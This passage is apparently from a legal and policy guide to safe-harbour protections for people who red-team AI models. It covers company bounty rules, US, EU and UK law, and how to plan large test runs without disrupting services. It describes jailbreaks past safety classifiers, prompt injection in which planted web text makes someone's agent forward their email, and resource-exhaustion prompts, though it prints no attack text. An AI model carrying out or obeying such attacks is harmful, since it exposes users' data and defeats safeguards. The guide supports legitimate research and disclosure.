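| Google, February 2025 | No legal promise | No | No legal promise | Google can cancel the programme at any time | None |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Security research only | Yes, to a limited extent | Microsoft | Microsoft can change the terms at any time | Confirms compliance and limits what it shares |
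| Meta, undated | Privacy and security flaws only | Yes, for security research | Meta | Meta can cancel or change the programme at any time | Confirms authorisation |
| xAI, February 2026 | No legal promise | No | No legal promise | No legal promise | None |

OpenAI is the only one of the six with a clear legal promise to people who test how its models behave. In its July 2024 policy, OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks but promised safe harbour for "model issues research" that followed the policy. That category was wider than the "academic model safety research" it had protected in January of that year. Anyone who wants to rely on the promise would need to check that it is still in the current rules, because OpenAI's short disclosure page, as it stood in June 2026, contained no legal promise and referred readers to the bug bounty for details.

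Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its scope, but Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, both in that policy and in its newer bounty rules. xAI also has a mailbox for jailbreaks, and Microsoft's reporting form has an option for "AI derived harm". A researcher could point to these invitations in a dispute to show that the companies want to hear about such flaws. But the invitations do not commit a company to keeping the reporter's account open or to not suing.

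Meta's policy is narrower still. The company is interested in privacy and security problems with its language models, such as ways of extracting their training data. The policy probably would not protect a researcher who shows that a Meta chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

#### Permission and its limits

Microsoft and Meta give security researchers more permission than Anthropic does. Both treat testing within their rules as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up copyright claims against researchers who bypass protections, and waive terms of service that conflict with the research. Anthropic promises only that it "will not pursue any legal action", subject to its own legal obligations. Researchers who test Anthropic's systems therefore have to keep to its terms of service or accept that it could close their accounts.

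Google's rules contain no promise not to sue. They require that testing "must not violate any law" but do not declare the testing authorised, so researchers have to work out for themselves whether it is legal. Microsoft also prohibits breaking the law, but avoids this problem by counting good-faith research as authorised for the purposes of that rule. Google also warns researchers to use a separate account for testing, because it cannot guarantee to restore an account it disables because of the testing.

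Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024). A researcher facing a claim for breach of contract could argue that a scientific test does not breach the policy. That defence is useful but weaker than a waiver, because Google could dispute whether the test's purpose was really scientific.

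#### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic each decide for themselves whether a researcher has acted in good faith or complied with their rules. Anthropic still reserves the "final and sole discretion" that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024, and protects only those who, "in our sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow its rules. It says it will generally presume good faith if they do so. Most researchers who report an ordinary software flaw will probably never find this a problem. In a dispute, however, the presumption gives the researcher little protection, because Anthropic can decide that it no longer applies.

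HackerOne opposes this arrangement in its guidance, but it has hosted a programme that used it. Anthropic used to run a separate disclosure programme on the platform. HackerOne listed that programme as protected by its Gold Standard, although the programme's rules reserved the same "final and sole discretion". Researchers who relied on the Gold Standard label without reading the rules would have thought they had more protection than they did. Anthropic (2026) moved new reports to the bug bounty on May 7.

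Meta's main promise is not to sue researchers or complain to the police if it decides, in its sole discretion, that they have complied with its terms "in all respects". It also promises not to take legal action over clear accidental or good-faith violations, so a minor slip should not remove all of a researcher's protection. Microsoft keeps the "sole right" to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith. It counts asking permission first strongly in researchers' favour, so it is safer to email before a borderline test than to explain it afterwards.

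Microsoft's safe harbour also covers only research that is consistent with its code of conduct, which applies to behaviour towards the company as well as to testing. The code bans, for example, profanity directed at an individual and contacting executives to press them to change a decision on a report. Microsoft lists penalties such as warnings and exclusion from the programme, not lawsuits. Still, it might argue that a researcher who broke these rules had lost the safe harbour, even if the testing was harmless.

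Anthropic protects researchers better than the others do when a policy changes. It can replace its policy at any time, but vulnerabilities already reported to it stay under the old one. This doesn't protect researchers who are still testing. Under Microsoft's terms, anyone who takes part after a change accepts the new version. Meta and Google can end their programmes at any time, and neither promises that earlier research will stay protected. Researchers should therefore save a dated copy of the policy before they begin, so they can later show what the company promised.

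Promises also differ in how much a researcher can recover if the company breaks them. Microsoft limits damages to $100. xAI, whose rules contain no safe harbour, limits them to $200 for any claim connected with its bounty. Microsoft also requires arbitration for most disputes with people in the United States. The limit on damages should not stop a researcher from citing Microsoft's promise as a defence if Microsoft sued. But it makes suing Microsoft for breaking the promise almost pointless, unless the researcher wants an order requiring it to stop.

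Microsoft has the most careful policy of the six on lawsuits by third parties. Like Meta, it will make it known that a researcher followed its rules. It also tries to prevent lawsuits. Before giving another affected company even anonymous details of a report, Microsoft will tell the researcher and get that company's written commitment not to sue or contact the police. It will share the researcher's name only if the researcher agrees in writing. A court could still order Microsoft to hand over information, and Microsoft will not pay for anyone's legal defence.

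### How a bug bounty differs from a safe harbour

A bug bounty sets out which findings a company will pay for, while a safe harbour sets out what it will not do to the people who test its products. Companies often put both in the same document, so "out of scope" can mean either that a report earns no money or that the tester has no protection. OpenAI separated the two meanings by protecting research on model behaviour without paying for it. Anthropic calls jailbreaks "out of scope for this program". Its legal promise covers only research that follows the programme's policy, so it is safer to assume that jailbreak research is neither paid nor protected.

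A company could promise legal protection for research on jailbreaks without paying for any of it. There are sensible reasons not to pay for every jailbreak. Brown and Jaycox, who worked on security and policy at Google, pointed out that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its impact on others is hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, and there may be an infinite number of them for any model. These problems make jailbreaks hard to price, but they are not reasons for a company to keep the right to sue the people who find them.

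OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for flaws that could cause harm but aren't conventional security vulnerabilities. Much of it concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web for a user. OpenAI accepts reports of attacks in which planted text takes over someone else's agent, if they work at least half the time. It also accepts reports of ways to get around its account restrictions. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. DIGIT put the maximum for OpenAI's separate security bounty at $100,000.

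The safety programme also accepts model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning. Someone who extracted the kind of hidden reasoning OpenAI was guarding when it warned Figueroa might now earn a reward. Jailbreaks in general remain excluded, as do outputs that are merely rude or that give information easily found with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that directly leads to user harm and has a specific fix. The announcement contains no promise about lawsuits or accounts, so a researcher has to look for one in the programme's full rules.

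#### Private bounties and confidentiality

Developers do pay for the most dangerous jailbreaks, but through private programmes whose participants they choose. On July 9, OpenAI turned a temporary contest into the permanent Bio Bounty Program (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model past its safeguards on a whole set of questions about biological threats. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, and may pay smaller amounts for partial success.

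Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* works in much the same way. Researchers apply, and Anthropic gives those it accepts harmful biological questions and free access to a version of its latest model. They try to get detailed answers past its Constitutional Classifiers, the system meant to block such answers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how accurate and detailed the answers are. Unlike ordinary users, participants have explicit permission to attack the model, as long as they use this access only for the authorised tests.

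In return, participants give up most of their freedom to publish. They may reveal that Anthropic's programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's permission to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it, and to disclose the test questions, details of the safeguards, or information about the models they tested. Anthropic may keep, share and publish the data they submit indefinitely.

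The case for secrecy is strong for a working method of extracting biological weapons advice, weaker for one that no longer works, and weaker still for general information about how well the model resisted. A researcher who found that the safeguards were poor might be unable to tell the public, so Anthropic would decide whether anybody heard about it. Brown and Jaycox described a different approach at Google, which they summed up as "we buy bugs, not silence". To qualify for a reward, researchers must allow time for a fix, but the company does not try to control which flaws they disclose. Google has since started a bounty specifically for AI products, with a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, according to SecurityWeek.

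These confidentiality agreements would also fit badly with Measure 3.5 of the EU code, which protects evaluators who publish their findings. If a signatory tried to meet its duty to give evaluators access only through a bounty like Anthropic's, it would be promising not to retaliate against them for publishing while barring them by contract from doing so. Researchers whose main aim is to inform the public should therefore read the confidentiality agreement before applying. They may prefer to test from outside the programme, even though they would lose its explicit permission, free access and possible reward.

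## What the law protects when no company has promised anything

No country is known to have a law written to protect people who test how AI models behave. Several have rules that protect people who look for security flaws, and those rules cover some AI testing. But the rules deal with prosecutions and lawsuits, so a company can usually still close a researcher's account.

Legal risk is lowest with models that anyone can download. Researchers who run Llama on their own machines don't access Meta's computers, so they face little risk under computer-misuse law, although Meta could still try to enforce the model's licence. Most of the legal uncertainty concerns models that a company runs on its own servers.

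### Hacking law in the United States

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, unauthorised access can lead to prosecution as well as a lawsuit. The Act bans seven kinds of conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*. The ban on obtaining information through unauthorised access matters most to testers. Congress passed the Act in 1986, when the internet connected about 2,000 computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has tried for years to narrow the Act. EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) argues that the Act doesn't explain what authorisation means and that courts have disagreed about what it covers.

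The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not broken the Act. The test is whether the "gates" to a part of a computer are open to a person, whatever their reasons for going in.

Van Buren v. United States helps people who test chatbots, because an account holder who asks how to make a bomb is using a service that is open to them, even if the terms forbid the question. However, the Court did not decide whether a contract alone can make access unauthorised or whether only a technical barrier can. A company could still argue that its terms make a forbidden prompt unauthorised access. That argument would be hard to win, because Van Buren had also broken his employer's rules and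 the Court ruled for him.

The legal status of jailbreaks is less certain, because the tester gets past something the developer built to stop them. The law professor Ido Kilovaty argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) that jailbreaking can be a crime. He reasons that a model's restrictions are code that keeps users away from certain content, so anyone who deliberately words a prompt to get past them has gone through a closed gate. In his view, the answer counts as "information" even if the model made it up, and a strangely worded prompt can show that the user acted on purpose. He compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website to make it reveal stored records. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who regards SQL injection as illegal.

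The comparison between jailbreaking and SQL injection is weaker than it first appears. SQL injection exposes records the attacker has no right to see, whereas a jailbreak usually makes the model write new text for the person who asked. Kilovaty also calls the restrictions "hard-coded", but many refusals come from training that makes certain answers less likely without strictly blocking them. A separate filter that blocks banned words is closer to what he describes.

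Kilovaty admits that Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump" is hard to apply to AI. He suggests that the law may have to look more closely at what the user intended and what the model produced. Looking at intent would favour good-faith testers, but looking at output might not. A tester's most useful finding is often that a model will write working malware, which is among the outputs Kilovaty most wants the law to punish. He cites no case in which a court has accepted his argument.

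The kind of attack also matters under the Act. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, examines different types of prompt injection separately. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own session affects nobody else's account, but one who plants instructions on a web page, so that a stranger's AI agent reads them and forwards the stranger's email, has obtained information they had no permission to see. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that the second kind of attack is hard to fit under the Act, which Congress designed for people who deliberately access a system themselves. Researchers testing such an attack should use their own agent and accounts.

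Companies also have to show harm before they can sue under the Act, most often a loss of at least $5,000. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court suggested that the loss should come from technological harm, such as corrupted files. A jailbreak normally damages nothing, though a company might try to count what it spent on investigating as a loss. The harm requirement makes a civil suit over an ordinary chatbot test less likely to succeed, but a company can still threaten to sue, and many researchers could not afford to defend themselves in court.

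### The Justice Department's policy

The U.S. Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research protects AI testers only in part. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of "a security flaw or vulnerability". The policy also limits prosecutions that rest only on breaches of terms of service, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022).

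Wilson Sonsini also warned that civil liability remained possible. The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue, and a state prosecutor can still bring charges under state computer-crime law. The department can change the policy without congressional approval.

The definition is as much of a problem for AI testers as the limited reach. A researcher who finds that a chatbot rates women's job applications lower than men's has probably not found a security flaw, so they cannot confidently rely on the department's promise about good-faith research. The limit on terms-of-service prosecutions may still protect them if they only sent ordinary prompts.

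By late 2024 the department had announced that it was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. This had not produced any protections a year later, when HackerOne (2025) told the White House's science and technology office that nobody had yet extended protection to research on whether AI is trustworthy in a broader sense. HackerOne asked the office to lead a government-wide effort to write clear rules.

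### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201 of US copyright law bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would let people study bias in generative AI models.

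HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and the firm OpenPolicy supported him and asked that the exemption also cover research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual images and copyright infringement. Klyman and other academic researchers filed comments in support, and Longpre spoke for the idea at the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) hearing on April 17. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research.

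App makers, copyright owners and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the petition. The disc licensers feared that the exemption would cover any disc player with AI in it. Others thought it was too early to make rules for such a new technology, or that lawmakers should make them. The opponents' most effective argument was that researchers were asking for the wrong thing, because contracts stood in their way. Steven Englund, who spoke for the copyright owners, said that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

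The Register agreed with him. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) called the work "socially important research" and found that it probably did not infringe copyright, but advised against an exemption. The petitioners had to show that section 1201 prevented their research. The evidence showed instead that companies prevented it by controlling their own platforms, which they could keep doing regardless of copyright law. The Register even cited Longpre and colleagues against the petition, because their paper acknowledged that a legal safe harbour would not stop account suspensions.

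She also concluded that the techniques researchers had described did not appear to break section 1201 in the first place:

| What a researcher does | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban, or uses a colleague's | Most district courts have held that logging in with valid details is not circumvention, even without permission |
| Waits between requests to avoid a rate limit | This keeps to the limit instead of getting round it |
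| Sends requests from changing internet addresses | A block that leaves other ways in does not effectively control access, according to at least one court |
| Words prompts to get past a model's safeguards | The safeguards do not appear to control access to a copyrighted work |

The Librarian adopted the Register's advice in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), which took effect on October 28. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* welcomed the reduced legal risk but noted that researchers did not get all the protection they wanted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy largely agreed. If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201 over a jailbreak, the researcher can now quote the Copyright Office in reply.

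An exemption would have been safer, because a court could disagree with the Register's reading of the law. Her reasoning also relied on evidence that she repeatedly called thin, and it concerned only models used over the internet. Someone who breaks the encryption on a model inside a phone to study its biases could still be liable, since the existing exemption covers only security research. The Register meant only that section 1201 does not forbid researchers from opening new accounts after a ban. She added that she was not endorsing the practice, and a company could still sue them for breach of contract.

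The next round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says that the Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which opponents contested. The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has sorted the petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its overview names only one, on repairing computer programs, so researchers will need the full notice of October 28, 2026, to see whether any class would cover AI testing. Supporters must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027, with replies due on March 22. The deadline for petitions was August 24, so new proposals must wait for the following round.

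### European protections for security research

Since 2023, Belgium has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's consent. They must intend no harm, do no more than is necessary, and report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They also need the centre's permission to publish. Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Portuguese researchers must report a flaw immediately and may not seek payment beyond their normal professional income. They also may not use methods such as phishing or flooding a service with traffic.

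Both countries protect the search for vulnerabilities, so their laws help most with research that is close to ordinary computer security. The EU's main cybersecurity directive defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. An attack that makes an AI agent hand over its user's files clearly fits that definition. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent might, if a court accepted that getting past a model's safeguards exploits a weakness in the product. A chatbot's bias against certain job applicants almost certainly does not, because no attacker is exploiting anything.

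Germany has no such exemption yet. Its criminal code bans overcoming the protection on data meant for others (section 202a) and making or obtaining tools to do so (section 202c). In November 2024 the justice ministry published a draft under which access would not be unauthorised if the person meant to find and report a security flaw and needed the access to find it. The government fell before parliament could pass the draft. In August 2026 the German Informatics Society was still calling for reform. Its white paper, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), also discusses trade-secret and copyright law, so changing the criminal code alone might not remove a researcher's civil risk. The society's announcement, *Zeit zu handeln* (Gesellschaft für Informatik), particularly stresses better treatment of volunteers who look for flaws.

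Latvia is also considering a safe harbour for security researchers. Its defence ministry was due to close a public consultation on the proposal on August 28, 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's weekly bulletin on security research policy.

These laws are all national, while most of the big developers are American. A Belgian researcher who meets the Belgian conditions has a good defence against prosecution in Belgium, but it may not help much if the developer sues in California over its terms of service. The exemptions also do not replace data protection law or make it legal to possess material that is illegal in itself.

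### The United Kingdom's narrow plan

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and has no defence for good-faith research. Campaigners have asked for one since January 2020. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected two amendments that would have created one, arguing that criminals could exploit the loophole (Computer Weekly, *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws*).

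The government then changed its position. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who "meet certain safeguards". On March 4, 2026, opposition Conservatives in the House of Lords supported the aims of a further amendment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). In May the government announced that its National Security Bill would include the reform.

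The details of the plan disappointed many researchers. According to people briefed on it, cited in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defence would apply only to the scanning of internet-connected systems. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council could use it, and about 300 people have that accreditation, or 0.4% of the sector's workforce. Anyone using the defence would have to do the scanning themselves and stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability.

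This would do almost nothing for people who test AI models. Sending prompts to a chatbot is not scanning, so even the 300 would be no better off. The duty to stop would also be unworkable for a jailbreak, because a model can give a different answer each time. A researcher has to keep going after the first success to show how reliably an attack works, which OpenAI's safety bounty requires for some reports. The plan leaves open whether the defence would apply when an AI agent does the testing.

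The government says it is still refining its proposal. Members of the House of Lords have proposed an amendment that would have ministers report within 12 months on whether good-faith researchers need a defence, and look at how other countries handle the question. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that a committee had sat twice in early September without reaching the amendment, and had one sitting left.

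### AI laws that overlook outside testers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 came first and inspired the other two, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. California's approach lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the means to check it. Outside testers could help a great deal with that checking, but none of the three laws is known to protect them.

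SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not a customer who finds the same danger by testing the released model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A researcher's finding might lead to such a report, but the report would not protect the researcher.

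Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers have to let these auditors in, but the audit requirement gives no rights to independent researchers whom a company would prefer to keep out. The audits may still tell the public more about how companies manage risk.

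Bills in Congress have not filled the gap either. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, covers employees and contractors. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligence and pause other advanced AI work until a new regulator is in place, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. *Policy Pulse* warned that bills which define "dangerous capability" have tended to cover the tools researchers use to find and demonstrate flaws. A bill meant to restrain developers could therefore make testing riskier unless it contains an exception for research.

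### Should governments replace promises with a statute?

The best reason for a statute is that it would apply to companies that have promised nothing, such as Midjourney. It could also protect researchers from prosecutors and third parties, and a court, rather than the developer, would settle disputes about good faith.

Researchers also need to know their legal position before they begin. One British researcher, whose company works with the police, told a senior officer about accessing a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups objected that nobody can get professional insurance or instruct colleagues on that basis. The US charging policy is much better than a private reassurance because it is public and defines the research it covers, but it still depends on the government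 in office.

Vallance's worry about criminals is the usual argument against such protection. British industry groups reply that the United States, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium all have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported that these make cybercriminals harder to prosecute. But these groups want the law changed, and their evidence is a lack of reported problems rather than a measured effect. Still, it is hard to see how the Belgian conditions would help many criminals, since they require researchers to report the flaw to the authorities and take nothing.

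The worry is stronger for AI models than for ordinary software, because someone who has extracted a recipe for a poison still has it after reporting the flaw. Any statute on model testing would therefore need to set conditions on what researchers do with dangerous answers, and legislators have little experience to draw on.

A poorly written statute could also leave researchers worse off than they expected. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, said that a defence tied to certifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Such a defence would probably exclude people like Southen and Boucher. Companies might also treat a narrow defence as the standard and see less reason to promise more. Laws can lapse too. The US protections for organisations that share information about cyber threats will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them again.

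On balance, there is a strong case for a statute that protects researchers from lawsuits and prosecution, provided that it covers harmful model behaviour and judges researchers by their conduct. The case for protecting their accounts from suspension is weaker, because a law that forced companies to keep serving anyone who claimed to be testing would make it harder to stop real abuse. Legislators could instead require developers to give reasons for suspensions and offer the kind of appeal that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

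## Testing without disrupting the service

Researchers who rely on a safe harbour promise have to keep to its conditions. The first condition of Measure 3.5, as Samwald and colleagues worded it, is that evaluators "do not intentionally disrupt model availability through the testing, unless expressly permitted". Customers of a hosted model share its servers, so a test that overloads them can cut off people who are not involved in the research.

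### Intent, disruption and permission

The word "intentionally" protects testers who make mistakes. Suppose a script meant to send 50 requests a minute has a bug and sends 5,000, slowing down other users' answers. The tester did not intend this, so the promise against retaliation still holds. The developer could still block the script to protect its other customers, since that would hardly count as retaliation.

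Protection is less certain if the tester notices the slowdown and lets the script run. They may not want to disrupt the service, but they know they are doing it, and many legal systems treat someone who is practically certain of a result as intending it. Testers should assume they lose protection if they carry on after learning of the problem.

The measure sets no threshold for disruption. An outage clearly counts, and a slowdown that other customers notice probably does too. Testers who only hit their own rate limit, the cap on how much each customer can send in a given time, probably haven't disrupted the service, because the developer's system rejects the excess requests.

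Permission has to be express, so a tester cannot infer it from a high rate limit or an unanswered email. The measure doesn't specify who at the company can give permission or in what form. Testers should get it in writing from someone who can speak for the company.

The fifth condition, which requires evaluators to follow the developer's public disclosure procedure, is about disclosing findings. A developer whose procedure also bans heavy traffic could argue that even an accidental overload breaks it, but this argument is weak. If the fifth condition also covered testing methods, the word "intentionally" in the first condition would have little effect.

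### Stricter rules in company policies

Company policies often forbid denial-of-service tests, which try to make a service unavailable by overloading it. IBM (2025), a signatory of the EU code, bans them in its safe harbour for security research, along with any other test that impairs access to a system. It also requires researchers to make "every effort" to avoid disrupting systems in use. Cerebras, a chip company that also runs AI models for customers, has the clearest rule on permission, banning load and stress testing "without explicit authorization".

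| Rules | What they forbid | Could an accident cost the tester protection? | How to get permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Intentional disruption of the model's availability | No | Express permission |
| IBM | Denial-of-service tests and others that impair access | Yes, if the test impairs access | Ask about doubtful conduct first |
| Anthropic, public bug bounty | Disruption, including through tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic" | Yes, at Anthropic's discretion | Send questions to the bounty team |
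| OpenAI, July 2024 bug bounty | Disrupting systems or harming user experience | Possibly | No route stated for load tests |
| Cerebras | Flooding, exhausting resources, degrading the service | Possibly | Explicit authorisation for load or stress tests |
| HackerOne, AI research statement | No specific ban, but "unnecessary damage to systems" may not be good faith | Probably not, if the tester designed the work to avoid harm | Ask about doubtful conduct first |

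The EU code takes a researcher's intent into account, but most of these companies do not. A careful researcher whose script goes wrong could therefore lose IBM's promise not to sue and its waiver of conflicting terms. GitHub, which hosts software code, avoids this problem by promising not to take legal action over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy. A developer that wants to ban denial-of-service tests without deterring careful researchers could make the same promise.

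OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to consumer products such as ChatGPT, forbid users to extract output "automatically or programmatically". A script that collects ChatGPT's answers breaks this rule even if it runs slowly, so automated tests should use the API, which has separate business terms. Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have their own version of the consumer terms and should check that instead.

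Opening extra accounts to speed up a test is risky too. OpenAI's May 2025 business terms prohibit customers from getting around usage limits or setting up the service to avoid them. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded the ban as still in force in July 2026 in *Prohibition on circumventing Usage Limits*. Splitting one study across six accounts to finish it six times as fast would almost certainly violate the ban. Cohere's *Usage Policy* also prohibits using automation to get around bans or usage limits.

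### Planning a run of 15,000 requests

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often three models help with fraud. She writes 500 prompts and sends each one to every model 10 times, since the answers vary. That makes 15,000 requests. At 50 requests a minute, the study takes five hours.

This is a small load for a large developer. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the lowest standard limits as 1,000 to 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model, so she would use at most 5% of her allowance. New customers may start with lower limits and should check their own.

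The number of requests doesn't fully measure the load on a service, because long answers take more computing power than short ones. Developers therefore also limit tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Fable 5.2 is 100,000 output tokens a minute. If the researcher tests one model at a time, sending 50 requests a minute, and the answers average 1,000 tokens, she uses half of that limit. If they average 3,000 tokens, she would need 150,000 tokens a minute, so she would have to slow down to 33 requests a minute. The 5,000 requests for that model would then take about two and a half hours instead of 100 minutes.

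She should also estimate the cost. Anthropic's lowest standard tier caps spending at $500 a month, after which the API stops working until the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit. If all three models were Anthropic's and requests cost more than about 3.3 cents each on average, the study would reach the cap before it finished.

#### Pace and hours

The researcher could begin with a trial of 150 requests, 50 for each model, at 10 a minute. This takes 15 minutes and lets her measure the normal response time and error rate. She can then raise the pace to 50 a minute by sending one request every 1.2 seconds. She would space the requests evenly because Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 a minute as one a second, so a sudden burst can cause errors even when the total is within the limit.

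A request cap enforced by the provider is safer than one written into the researcher's script. Anthropic lets customers set lower limits for a workspace, which is a subdivision of their account. If the researcher caps her workspace at 50 requests a minute, a bug in her script cannot push 5,000 through. The cap also protects her colleagues, who share the organisation's overall limit.

She could instead submit the prompts as a batch, which waits in a queue until the model processes it. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, so the whole study would fit. Batching works for fixed prompts but not for attacks in which each message depends on the model's previous answer.

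At 50 requests a minute, the time of day makes little difference to a developer with customers around the world. Having somebody watch the test matters more, so a run during working hours is better than an unattended one overnight. Quiet hours do matter for a small service, such as a shop's chatbot. The researcher should also avoid starting during an outage or just after a major launch, when the service may already be under strain.

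#### When to stop

A stopping rule should distinguish between the tester reaching a rate limit and problems with the developer's service. Chen (2026) explains in *Anthropic API rate limits* that error 429 means the customer has hit a limit, while error 529 means Anthropic is at capacity. After a 429, the script should wait for the time specified in the reply. After repeated 529s, it should pause altogether, even though 50 requests a minute are very unlikely to have caused the problem.

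For example, the researcher could pause for 30 minutes if more than five of the last 250 requests return a 529 error, or if the typical response time is double what it was in the trial. A second pause would end the run for the day, and a request from the developer would end it immediately. Retries should count towards the limit of 50 requests a minute. Otherwise, a script that instantly resends every failed request will send the most traffic when the service is least able to handle it.

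#### What to record

If the developer later accuses her of deliberate disruption, the researcher will need evidence of what she planned and did. She should keep:

- the plan, with the calculation, pace and stopping rule, emailed to a colleague before the first request so that its date is easy to prove;
- dated copies of the developer's rules and of her account's limits;
- a log of every request, with its time, account, model version, length, response time, error code and identification number;
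- a note of every pause, the reason for it and when the run resumed;
- all correspondence with the developer.

Anthropic's API responses include how much of the rate limit remains, so a researcher's log of them can prove how far below the limit she stayed. The developer can use the request identification numbers to compare her log with its own. These records don't prove her intent, but if she capped her traffic and stopped at the first sign of trouble, it would be hard to argue that she meant to disrupt the service.

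### Tests that are about availability

Some researchers study availability itself. A short prompt can sometimes lead a model to write tens of thousands of tokens. An attacker could send many such prompts to slow the service down or run up the bill of a business whose chatbot uses the model. Researchers who test these prompts cannot claim that they used so much computing power by accident, because they are trying to do so.

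Researchers who find an attack that makes a model produce very long answers can usually demonstrate it without overloading the service. If an ordinary answer takes 500 tokens and the attack produces 50,000, each attack generates as much text as 100 ordinary requests. A handful of requests, with a cap on the length of each answer, is enough to measure this and would probably not disrupt the service. If the model can be downloaded, researchers can run the whole test on their own machines.

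However, even a few such requests to a hosted model may break a company's rules. Cerebras bans attempts at "resource exhaustion", and the *Security Policy* of Lakera, an AI security company, counts exhausting resources by any method as denial of service. Researchers should therefore ask the company before running even a small test.

Testing whether the attack would bring a service down requires sending a flood of requests, so the researcher needs the company's express permission. The request for permission should specify the model and account, the maximum number of simultaneous requests, the dates and hours, and the point at which the test will stop. It should also give a phone number that the company can call during the test. The company's reply should state that the test may affect availability.

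An even safer option is to ask for a separate copy of the model, on the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies, because overloading an isolated machine doesn't affect customers. If the model runs on another company's cloud, the researcher should ask whether that company has also agreed to the testing. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for example, excludes systems that its service providers own or control, even if they appear under an Anthropic web address.

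Permission to test should be worded carefully. In 2024, Cohere's *Usage Guidelines* allowed "intentional stress testing of the API", which could mean flooding it with traffic or trying difficult prompts. Cohere's newer policy, last updated in November 2024, exempts research only if the company specifically authorises it or its disclosure policy permits it.

### Agents that act on other people's systems

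An AI agent can put far more load on an outside website than on the model. Suppose the 15,000 requests go to agents, and each request leads an agent to open 20 pages on the same site. At 50 requests a minute, the site receives 1,000 page loads a minute and 300,000 in total. A large retailer might not notice, but a local charity's website could fail.

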